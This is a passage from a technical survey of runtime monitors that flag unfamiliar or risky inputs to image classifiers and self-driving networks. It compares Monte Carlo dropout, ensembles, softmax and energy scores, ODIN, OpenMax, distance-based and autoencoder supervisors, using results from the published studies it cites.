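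Dropout passes have even more in common, because they all use one set of trained weights. In the same test, dropout remained very confident about some of the letters, while the ensemble's uncertainty about letters rose much faster as the number of predictions increased. But ensembles can also be overconfident in the way Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, and averaging reveals this only if the members choose different classes.

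### Is Monte Carlo dropout Bayesian?

If dropout passes really were samples from a Bayesian neural network, we would have a principled reason to trust their spread. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, and the network averages its predictions over the posterior. Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest match from a family of simpler distributions.

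Gal and Ghahramani chose the family that dropout itself produces, in which whole columns of each weight matrix are randomly zero. If q is a distribution in this family and ω stands for all the weights, the best match minimises

−Σ_n ∫ q(ω) log p(y_n | x_n, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The sum runs over the training examples. The first term is the average prediction loss under random weights, which the training program can estimate by running each example once with a random set of neurons off. The second term measures how far q is from the prior p(ω), and is approximately weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Together the two terms make up the loss that engineers already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. By this argument, ordinary dropout training has already found q, and each dropout pass uses weights sampled from it.

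The argument assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but common practice is less strict. Gal and Ghahramani's digit network used dropout only before the last inner layer, and the CIFAR-10 network that Weiss and Tonella tested had none before its output layer.

The dropout distribution may also be a poor match for a posterior, which should narrow as evidence accumulates. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that the dropout distribution can stay the same even when every training example is copied many times. The paper concedes that this case is somewhat contrived, but the cause is general, because the engineer sets the dropout rate and the data do not change it. Gal and Ghahramani's theory does call for less weight decay as the number of examples grows, but this changes the weights, not the dropout rate.

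Researchers also disagree about how the dropout rate affects the spread. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and found almost the same uncertainty once training had finished, as if the weights had compensated. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) says that higher rates give more uncertainty. It treats dropout as an approximate bootstrap, with each reduced network standing in for one trained on a different resample of the data. It also notes that switching off neurons at prediction time doesn't fully reproduce the effect of training on different data. A uniformly wider spread would not matter for a monitor, since the scores would stay in the same order.

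In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested dropout on problems simple enough to solve exactly. Dropout gave zero probability to the true model, and its predictive distribution had several separate peaks, unlike the true distribution. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the one the engineer intended.

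A further criticism applies only to Gaussian dropout, not to ordinary Monte Carlo dropout. Gaussian dropout multiplies activations by random noise instead of switching neurons off. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) shows that the prior used to justify this variant generally gives a posterior whose total probability is infinite, so there is no valid posterior to approximate.

In the most worrying result for a monitor, dropout was more confident midway between two clusters of training data than at their centres. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) summarises this result from earlier work by Foong and others. With this fault, a camera system trained only on images taken at noon and midnight could be most confident at dusk.

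Dropout may still be able to detect unfamiliar inputs. Mitros and colleagues found that Bayesian methods, a group in which they included dropout, generally outperformed a plain network at recognising images from other datasets. But the Bayesian argument is too weak to replace testing, and dropout has performed less well in tests on other tasks.

### Comparing the methods on four image tasks

Weiss and Tonella ran the most thorough comparison of these methods as monitors in 2021 and extended it in 2022. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, European traffic signs and ImageNet. For the first three tasks, they trained single networks, which they ran both with and without dropout, and ensembles of 50 networks. For ImageNet, they used eight ready-made networks, so they could test only plain softmax and dropout.

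The 2022 version adds networks with Flipout layers, which draw random weights for each prediction from distributions learned in training. It covers 246 trained networks and more than three billion predictions. The researchers used ordinary validation images to set thresholds for target false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They tested each monitor on ordinary and corrupted images, using a score that combines accuracy on accepted inputs with the share of inputs accepted.

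Every monitor was useful. On corrupted digits, for example, the plain network was right 76% of the time. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, most monitors raised accuracy on the accepted images above 95%, but they typically had to reject about half of the images.

No method ranked first on every task. On digits, a plain network scored by the gap between its two highest softmax outputs had the best average rank. An ensemble scored by predictive entropy came first on CIFAR-10, and an ensemble scored by the variation ratio came first on traffic signs. The table gives the average ranks over the three tasks among 15 combinations of method and score, where lower is better.

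| | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Mean softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2.83 | 6.08 | 7.61 | 6.31 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.33 | 7.19 | 6.11 | 6.92 |
| Flipout | 12.17 | 12.94 | 13.11 | 12.28 |

Plain softmax confidence, which takes a single pass, had an average rank of 6.22, so dropout was no better overall than the simple method it was supposed to improve on. The results on ImageNet were similar. Among seven combinations, dropout with mean softmax had an average rank of 3.34, and plain softmax confidence had 3.56. In the 2021 version, which ranks 11 combinations, ensembles with the variation ratio also came first, with an average rank of 3.94 against 5.14 for plain softmax confidence.

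The ensemble's lead depended heavily on the score, and with mutual information as the score, the same networks ranked below plain softmax. Part of the lead came from better predictions, since the CIFAR-10 ensemble was 86% accurate before any monitoring, compared with 82% for a single network.

The variation ratio's good results should also be read with caution. With M predictions it can take only about M different values, and every input with a unanimous vote scores exactly 0. If the predictions are unanimous for 95% of ordinary images, a threshold can reject either at most 5% of them or all of them. This probably explains why, on the digits with a target of 10% false alarms, the ensemble with the variation ratio accepted 95% of ordinary images, while most other monitors accepted about 88%.

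On corrupted digits, the ensemble with the variation ratio accepted 65% of the images and got 91% of those right, while plain softmax confidence accepted 49% and got 96% right. The combined score gives equal weight to accuracy and acceptance, so it favoured the more lenient ensemble. An engineer building a safety-critical system could well prefer the plain network, which made less than half as many errors per accepted image. The ensemble's advantage was clearer on CIFAR-10, where both monitors accepted 83% of ordinary images, and the ensemble was right on 94% of those it accepted, compared with 89% for the plain network.

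Weiss and Tonella also tried every ensemble size from 2 to 50 and every number of dropout passes from 2 to 100. About 20 predictions were enough for close to the best accuracy on accepted inputs, except with the variation ratio, which may need many more to set a precise threshold. They recommend ensembles when there is enough computing power, and otherwise dropout or plain softmax.

These results provide little evidence of how well the monitors flag classes the networks weren't trained on, because the study's unfamiliar images were all corrupted versions of familiar ones. The corruption cut the plain network's accuracy from 97% to 76% on digits, but only from 79% to 78% on traffic signs, and it made no measurable difference on CIFAR-10. The traffic sign and CIFAR-10 tasks, two of the three behind the average ranks, therefore mainly tested how well the monitors caught ordinary mistakes.

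### Does disagreement explain why ensembles work?

Ensembles are usually thought to work because their members disagree more as inputs move away from the training data. If so, mutual information should be the ideal score for flagging unfamiliar inputs, because it measures only disagreement. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using five networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar inputs came from nine other datasets, which included other everyday objects, wildlife, textures, medical images and random noise.

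The table shows the share of foreign images accepted (FPR95), averaged over the nine datasets. Lower is better. The energy score is minus the logarithm of exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K), where f_k is the raw score for class k, so it is high when all the raw scores are low.

| Score | Single network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 62.1% | 58.0% |
| Mutual information | not applicable | 78.8% |
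| Energy | 47.7% | 43.4% |

Disagreement was a worse signal than the entropy of a single network, especially on the wildlife photographs (90% against 59%).

The first row of the two-class example shows why. Each network was undecided between classes on most foreign images, and predictions that are all spread out cannot differ much from one another. Mutual information was therefore low on many images where it should have been high. The exception was a dataset of foreign images that other researchers had selected because a trained network was confident about them. On these images, the members were often confident in different classes, as in the second row, so mutual information gave the best result.

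Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a related conclusion using inputs from familiar classes. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − [p(1)² + … + p(K)²]. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

U(p̄) = variance among the members + average U of the members

For the pair (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the total is 0.50, of which 0.48 is variance and 0.02 is the members' own uncertainty.

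Abe and colleagues applied this to ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, using test images that were corrupted or came from newly collected datasets. Variance was higher on the unfamiliar images. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the difference in variance almost disappeared. Disagreement therefore added very little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

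Xia and Bouganis offer another reason why ensembles still help. With a threshold on its score, each member can detect foreign images by itself, and different members miss different images. When the engineer averages their scores, the members that detect an image can outweigh one that misses it, just as averaging helps in classification. Measured by log loss, the averaged detector is guaranteed to do at least as well as its members do on average, but not to beat the best of them.

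If this explanation is right, it makes sense to average whichever score already works best for one network. Averaging the energy score across networks gave the best overall result in the comparison. But a single network's energy score also did better on average than the entropy of all five networks. The ensemble's entropy was still better on foreign classes that closely resembled the familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.76.

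An engineer who can retrain the system can also use a single larger network instead of an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The two performed almost equally well, and both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble gives better uncertainty estimates than its members, but they found that a large enough single network can match it.

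## Building a supervisor from the outputs and activations of one pass

One ordinary pass through a classifier produces softmax outputs, the raw class scores behind them and the activations of every inner layer. A supervisor can compute an anomaly score from any of these. Softmax and energy scores need only the trained network, while the other methods in common use also need tuning or a record of how the network responded to its training data.

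### Softmax confidence and ODIN

The simplest anomaly score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p(k)

where p(k) is the softmax output for class k. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for other methods to beat, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still considered it hard to surpass five years later. It needs no settings except the threshold. Its main weakness is that the softmax output hardly changes once one class is well ahead. With three classes, raw scores of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both give a confidence above 0.9999.

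ODIN, a method from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_T(k) = exp(f_k/T) / [exp(f_1/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)]

At a high temperature T, such as 1,000, the largest of the K outputs is approximately (1/K)[1 + (f_max − f̄)/T], where f_max is the highest raw score and f̄ is the average. Confidence then keeps rising as the highest score's lead over the average grows.

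ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it. It computes the gradient, which shows how the confidence would respond to a change in each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence in the predicted class c:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_T(c))

Altering the image in this way usually raises the network's confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes them easier to separate. ODIN needs a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass for the altered image, so it takes more computation than a single ordinary pass. It still counts as a supervisor because it does not measure the spread of several predictions.

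ODIN cut the share of foreign images accepted (FPR95) from 34.7% to 4.3% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 38.9% to 23.4% on another. The foreign images came from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each foreign dataset, which an engineer usually can't do for inputs nobody has seen yet. They reported that the choice of foreign images for tuning seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε without any foreign images.

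### The energy score

The energy score that Xia and Bouganis tested, E(x) = −ln[exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)], uses the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. Raw scores of (12, 2, 2) and (6, −4, −4) give identical softmax outputs at every temperature because the gaps between classes are the same. Their energies are about −12 and −6, and the higher energy makes the second input look more unfamiliar.

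Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed how the two scores are related:

ln(max_k p(k)) = E(x) + f_max

Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top score than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between the groups. In one example, a network gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

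Across six foreign datasets, replacing softmax confidence with energy reduced the average share of foreign images accepted at this threshold from 51.0% to 33.0%. Energy was only slightly better at ranking images overall. The average AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.919, but it fell on textures and house numbers.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how probable an input is, because training raises the score of the correct class and so lowers the energy of familiar inputs. But the standard training loss depends only on the softmax outputs, which stay the same if every raw score rises by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't fix the overall level of energy, so engineers have to test on their own network whether energy separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

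Some classes receive higher raw scores than others on familiar data even when the evidence for them is no stronger. To try to correct for this, *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average raw score before computing the energy, then combines the result with other signals.

### OpenMax

OpenMax (Bendale and Boult, 2015, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*) replaces the softmax layer with one that includes an "unknown" class. It uses the pattern of raw scores across all classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually also raises the scores for other sharks and large fish, whereas an artificial image designed to fool the network may raise the hammerhead score without raising the related ones.

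To build and run OpenMax:

1. For each class, average the raw-score vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure each image's distance from its class average and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new input, measure the distance d_i to the average of each of its ten highest-scoring classes.
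4. Reduce each of those classes' raw scores according to this distance, and give what was removed to the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 scores. Reject the input if the unknown class wins or the winning class has too low a probability.

The fitted distribution gives the probability that an input is an outlier for class i:

F_i(d_i) = 1 − exp(−[(d_i − τ_i)/λ_i]^κ_i)

where τ_i, λ_i and κ_i are the location, scale and shape of the curve. The class keeps a share 1 − w_i F_i(d_i) of its score, where the weight w_i falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth. Suppose that the top class has a raw score of 10 and an outlier probability of 0.8. It keeps 28% of its score, or 2.8, and the other 7.2 goes to the unknown class, which may now win. (The formula printed in the paper uses 1 − F_i in place of F_i, which would penalise the most typical inputs. The version here follows the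 paper's description in words.)

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 15,000 images from classes absent from training and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than a softmax confidence threshold did. It was weakest on classes closely related to known ones, such as an unfamiliar shark species, because their pattern of scores may look normal. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances caught more foreign images but rejected too many ordinary ones.

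### Mahalanobis distance

The remaining methods use activations from inside the network, usually from the last inner layer. Familiar images of the same class tend to cluster there, so a supervisor can measure how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the activations vary together, while Euclidean distance treats all directions alike.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average activation vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. With h(x) for the activations of input x, the anomaly score is

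s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose that, in pictures of cars, one neuron responds to wheels and another to headlights. Measure both as differences from their averages, in standard deviations, and suppose that their correlation is 0.9. For a point (a, b), the squared Mahalanobis distance is then

(a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

| Picture | Activations (wheels, headlights) | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
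|---|---|---|---|
| Both features stronger than average | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Strong wheels, weak headlights | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 20 |

Both points are the same Euclidean distance from the centre, and each activation is only one standard deviation from its average, but the second point doesn't fit the correlation between the activations. If the cluster follows a normal distribution and distance accounts for that correlation, about 59% of car pictures lie farther out than the first point, but only about 1 in 22,000 than the second.

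Lee and colleagues justify assuming a normal distribution by pointing out that normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix lead to a softmax classifier. This shows that the assumption is compatible with softmax, but it doesn't show that real activations satisfy it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the activations of each class and found that the activations were not normally distributed.

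The plain method also did worse than its reputation suggests. On a CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 45.5% of images of house numbers, compared with 67.5% for softmax confidence and 13.5% for ODIN. Adding a small input change like ODIN's reduced this to 7.7%, and combining distances from all the layers as well reduced it to 3.6%. However, the input change brings back the gradient computation, and to combine the layers, the engineer has to choose a weight for each one using validation data.

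### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour supervisor makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. Sun and colleagues scale each activation vector to length 1, store the vectors of all the training images, and use the distance to the k-th nearest one as the anomaly score:

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖, where z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖

The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50, measuring the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour instead of the first, so a single odd training image cannot make a foreign input look familiar. Storing 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers takes about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. Mahalanobis distance needs only the class averages and one covariance matrix, but inverting that matrix can be numerically unstable.

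Sun and colleagues compared five methods on the same CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the share of foreign images accepted, where lower is better.

| Score | House numbers | Photographs of places | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 53.8% | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
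| Nearest neighbours | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best method on house numbers and the worst on places, a difference its average does not show. Nearest neighbours had the best average but came first on neither of these datasets. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still used the method as its measure of unfamiliarity.

### Surprise adequacy and boxes

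Software testers developed a similar family of scores to find test inputs that a network's training had not prepared it for. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed two measures of how surprising an input's activations are.

The density version estimates how crowded the training data are around the new activations. For n training examples x_1, …, x_n that the network assigns to the same class, the score is

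−ln{[K(h(x) − h(x_1)) + … + K(h(x) − h(x_n))] / n}

where K is a bell-shaped function that is highest at zero. Many nearby examples make the sum large and the surprise low.

The distance-ratio version works only for classifiers. It finds the training example nearest to the input among those the network assigns to the same class, then divides the distance between the two by the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. The same distance from the input therefore counts as more surprising where two classes lie close together. If the input is 3 away from the example, the surprise is 0.5 when the nearest other class is 6 away from the example and 1.5 when it is 2 away.

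Both versions become slow with large training sets. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), an industrial study of autonomous driving, replaced the density estimate with a Mahalanobis distance, using a separate covariance matrix for each class. The supervisor computes these matrices in advance, so the time per prediction does not grow with the training set, as *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) points out. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for selecting test inputs, included all three versions in its experiments.

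The engineer also has to choose which layer to use. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cite a case in which the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.99 and another layer of the same network gave 0.82. They sped up the computation by as much as 97%. They also found that the scores could change considerably when they retrained the same network.

Box abstraction is simpler. For each class, the supervisor records the lowest value l_j and the highest value u_j that each neuron j reached on the training data. It accepts a new input of that class only if

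l_j ≤ h_j(x) ≤ u_j for every neuron j

Outside-the-Box, which Guérin and colleagues tested, works this way. The check is very fast, but a single box ignores correlations between values. In the car example, it would accept the picture with strong wheels and weak headlights because each value is within its usual range. Several smaller boxes per class can fit the cluster more closely.

### Three supervisors on four networks

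Most of these results come from the researchers who invented each method. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, compared softmax confidence, ODIN and OpenMax on four networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The unfamiliar inputs were 10,000 images each of Tiny ImageNet, house numbers and random noise. For each network, they chose one configuration of ODIN and one of OpenMax for all three datasets. The table gives AUROC for the most accurate version of each network.

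| Network | Foreign images | Softmax confidence | ODIN | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| | House numbers | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.932 |
| | Noise | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.849 | 0.865 | 0.835 |
| | House numbers | 0.893 | 0.882 | 0.854 |
| | Noise | 0.330 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
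| | House numbers | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| | Noise | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.956 |
| Wide ResNet-40 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.865 | 0.878 | 0.854 |
| | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.865 |
| | Noise | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.875 |

ODIN was slightly better than softmax confidence on Tiny ImageNet for every network, but its lead was much smaller than in the original tests. On house numbers, it did worse than softmax confidence for three of the four networks. Some classes appear in both Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so no supervisor could have separated the two datasets perfectly.

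The most striking result is ODIN's AUROC of 0.055 for VGG16 on noise, which means that it almost always rated noise as less suspect than a real photograph. To reject 95% of the noise images, it would have had to reject 99.8% of the ordinary ones. Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise produced stronger responses in VGG16 than the training images did, so it looked like a very clear example of a known class. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to 0.945 on VGG16 but made it very poor on the other three networks, and an engineer who had not tested noise would have had no reason to try it.

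The researchers also saved each network every 10 epochs (passes through the training data). On Tiny ImageNet, detection improved almost in step with the network's accuracy. The pattern was weaker on house numbers and absent on noise. Among saved versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.2 on house numbers. Poorly tuned settings can't fully explain this, because softmax confidence has no settings to tune and its AUROC varied too.

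*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found the same link between accuracy and AUROC. However, the supervisors missed more foreign images on the most accurate networks, probably partly because those networks had begun to overfit. OpenMax had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence in five of six training runs in that study, but in only one of the 12 comparisons in the table above.

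Szyc (2022), in *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, also found that slightly different versions of one network can give drastically different detection results. An engineer should therefore test a supervisor again after every retraining, even if the network's accuracy has not changed. No method was best for every pair of familiar and foreign datasets, but the local outlier factor was the most stable in Szyc's large-scale tests. It compares the density of the training data around an input with the density around that input's neighbours.

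### Feature collapse

Distance-based supervisors rely on foreign inputs producing unusual activations. Feature collapse occurs when a foreign input produces activations similar to those of familiar inputs. Training optimizes the network to separate its known classes, so it can discard any difference that does not help, as Li and colleagues' network did with dogs and cats. Changing the distance formula cannot recover a difference that the activations no longer contain.

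Distance-aware networks try to preserve such differences during training. Many modern networks contain residual layers, which add a learned change g(x) to their input: h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor c, with c below 1. Then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖

so two different inputs cannot end up at the same point. A technique called spectral normalisation enforces the limit by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches distances too much. The network then needs an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, such as a Gaussian process, a statistical model with this property. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, combines the two and needs only one pass per prediction.

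The guarantee does not hold for a whole image classifier. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the last inner layer in Sun and colleagues' network has 512, so any continuous function from all possible images to that layer must map some different images to the same point. Pixel distance also doesn't reliably reflect differences in meaning. Images of a dog and a cat in the same pose may be close together, and keeping them slightly apart is not enough for a monitor to flag the dog.

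Contrastive training pulls the activations of each class together and pushes different classes apart. With it, the nearest-neighbour supervisor in Sun and colleagues' tests accepted an average of 11.1% of foreign images, down from 29.2%. But it still accepted 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images.

Liu and colleagues instead continued training a network with many unlabelled foreign images, adding a penalty that raised the energy of those images and lowered the energy of familiar ones. The average share of foreign images accepted fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. How well this works in operation depends on whether the foreign inputs resemble the ones used in training. All of these remedies also require retraining, so the engineer can no longer add a supervisor to a finished network.

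### Checking for the features a prediction needs

A monitor can also check whether the network has found the features that its answer should depend on. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues built such a monitor for a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image from a landing aircraft (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, 2026). European aviation guidance calls for developers to monitor a network's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs.

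The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each one with 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues used sparse dictionary learning to find 512 recurring patterns, or "atoms", in these numbers, so that a combination of only eight atoms approximates any patch. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the look of a particular simulator.

They compared how often each atom was active in images from four sources, two simulators and two satellite services. They labelled the half of the atoms whose rates varied least between sources "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". Contentful atoms made up about 82% of what the network's final layer relied on.

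The monitor combines the network's patch representations into one summary, giving more weight to the patches that influenced the prediction most, and checks which atoms are active in it. With a_j equal to 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not, the probability that the prediction has enough support is

σ(b + β_1 a_1 + … + β_512 a_512)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The constant b cannot be positive and the weights β_j cannot be negative, so the monitor leans towards rejection unless it finds evidence for acceptance. A penalty during fitting sets most of the weights to zero.

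The resulting monitor used only 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them contentful, and reached an AUROC of 0.96. When the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can also see which expected features were missing, which a Mahalanobis distance does not show.

However, the test was fairly easy, because the unacceptable images were crops of the same scenes with all four runway corners outside the frame, and the monitor had trained on other crops of this kind. The result shows that the monitor can tell whether a runway is in view, but not that it can detect inaccurate corner positions on a visible runway. Valentin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope when the features are missing, whereas Guérin and colleagues use the term for any input that the network gets wrong.

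The labels also depend on the variety of the image sources. If all four show only clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will look contentful. Relying on contentful atoms is also not enough to make predictions accurate. A second network, which had not been pretrained, relied on them almost as much as the first, at 80%, but its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

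## Building a supervisor that sees only the input

Some supervisors only compare each input with the network's training images. They need those images, but not their labels or the network's weights or activations. The most common kind uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If the autoencoder has learned to rebuild only familiar images well, a badly rebuilt image is probably unfamiliar.

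### The autoencoder and its variational form

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. To build a supervisor from them:

1. Train both parts together on the network's training images, so that each rebuilt image is as close as possible to the original.
2. Compress and rebuild each new input x, which gives x′.
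3. Use the average squared difference between the two as the anomaly score:

s(x) = [(x_1 − x′_1)² + … + (x_D − x′_D)²] / D

where D is the number of pixel values. The code must be much shorter than the image. Otherwise the autoencoder could simply copy every input, familiar or not.

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) trains an autoencoder on 60,000 MNIST digits, then uses it to find one picture of a shoe among 10,000 new digits. The shoe has the highest reconstruction error of all the images, at 0.062.

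A variational autoencoder replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. For an image x, the encoder produces a distribution q(z | x), and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code z drawn at random from it. Training maximises the right-hand side of

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where p(x) is the probability density, or likelihood, that the model gives the image. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second is a penalty that grows as the codes move away from p(z), a distribution fixed in advance. The exact likelihood is too expensive to compute, so a supervisor can use minus the right-hand side as its anomaly score. An image then looks suspect if the decoder rebuilds it badly or if it needs an unusual code.

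*Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes a simpler score, for which the supervisor draws several codes and measures only the rebuilding error. The supervisor repeats its decoding step, but the monitored network still runs only once.

### SelfOracle

Together with Weiss and Tonella, Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used autoencoders to predict when a self-driving car was about to fail. The car's network turns each camera image into a steering angle. It is hard to call any one angle wrong, so they counted failures of the whole car, meaning collisions and departures from the road. Their tool, SelfOracle, works as follows:

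1. Record camera images during normal driving, train an autoencoder on them and compute its error on each one.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal errors should exceed it.
3. On the road, average the errors of the last few frames, so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.
4. Raise an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold.

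In one example, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was about 0.038. A target of 1% false alarms puts the threshold at about 0.065.

The researchers tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator made by the education company Udacity. They ran three steering networks on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 drives. One condition matched the training data, and the others added a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. An alarm counted as a success only if it came during a window of about three seconds. The window ended more than four seconds before the failure, to leave time for a fallback.

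They compared five kinds of autoencoder or similar network with DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of training images. The false alarm rates in the table are for normal driving.

| Monitor | AUROC | Failures predicted (5% target) | False alarms | Failures predicted (1% target) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 55.9% | 0.2% |
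| Autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 59.7% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, five layers | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Next-frame predictor | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 4.0% |

Stocco and Calzana report in their summary that an autoencoder predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead, with 1% false alarms in normal driving. However, in their detailed results, the false alarm rate for the 77% figure is 4.6%. At the stricter setting, the autoencoder predicted 56% of failures.

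The next-frame predictor, which predicts each image from the ones before it, ranked dangerous moments almost as well as the best autoencoder. It raised no false alarms, which suggests that it predicted few failures because its threshold was far too high.

The six-second figure also calls for caution. Performance hardly fell when the researchers required earlier alarms, but they warn that this may be because the drives were designed so that bad conditions built up gradually. A monitor that detected only worsening weather would also have seemed to predict crashes.

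In the altered conditions, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms at the 5% setting came before a failure. Most of the others came when the images looked unfamiliar but the car stayed on the road.

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) extended the method and added a fallback that made the car slow down, brake hard or leave autonomous mode when the error rose too high. In the same simulator, the best version predicted between 80% and 93% of failures, depending on the steering network, and the fallback prevented 89% of the predicted failures.

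### A perfect score on fog and city streets

Henriksson and colleagues did even better in 2019. They trained a variational autoencoder on simulated images of a sunny highway and used its likelihood bound as the anomaly score. The unfamiliar images were 787 views of a foggy highway and 488 of city streets, and the AUROC was 1 for both sets.

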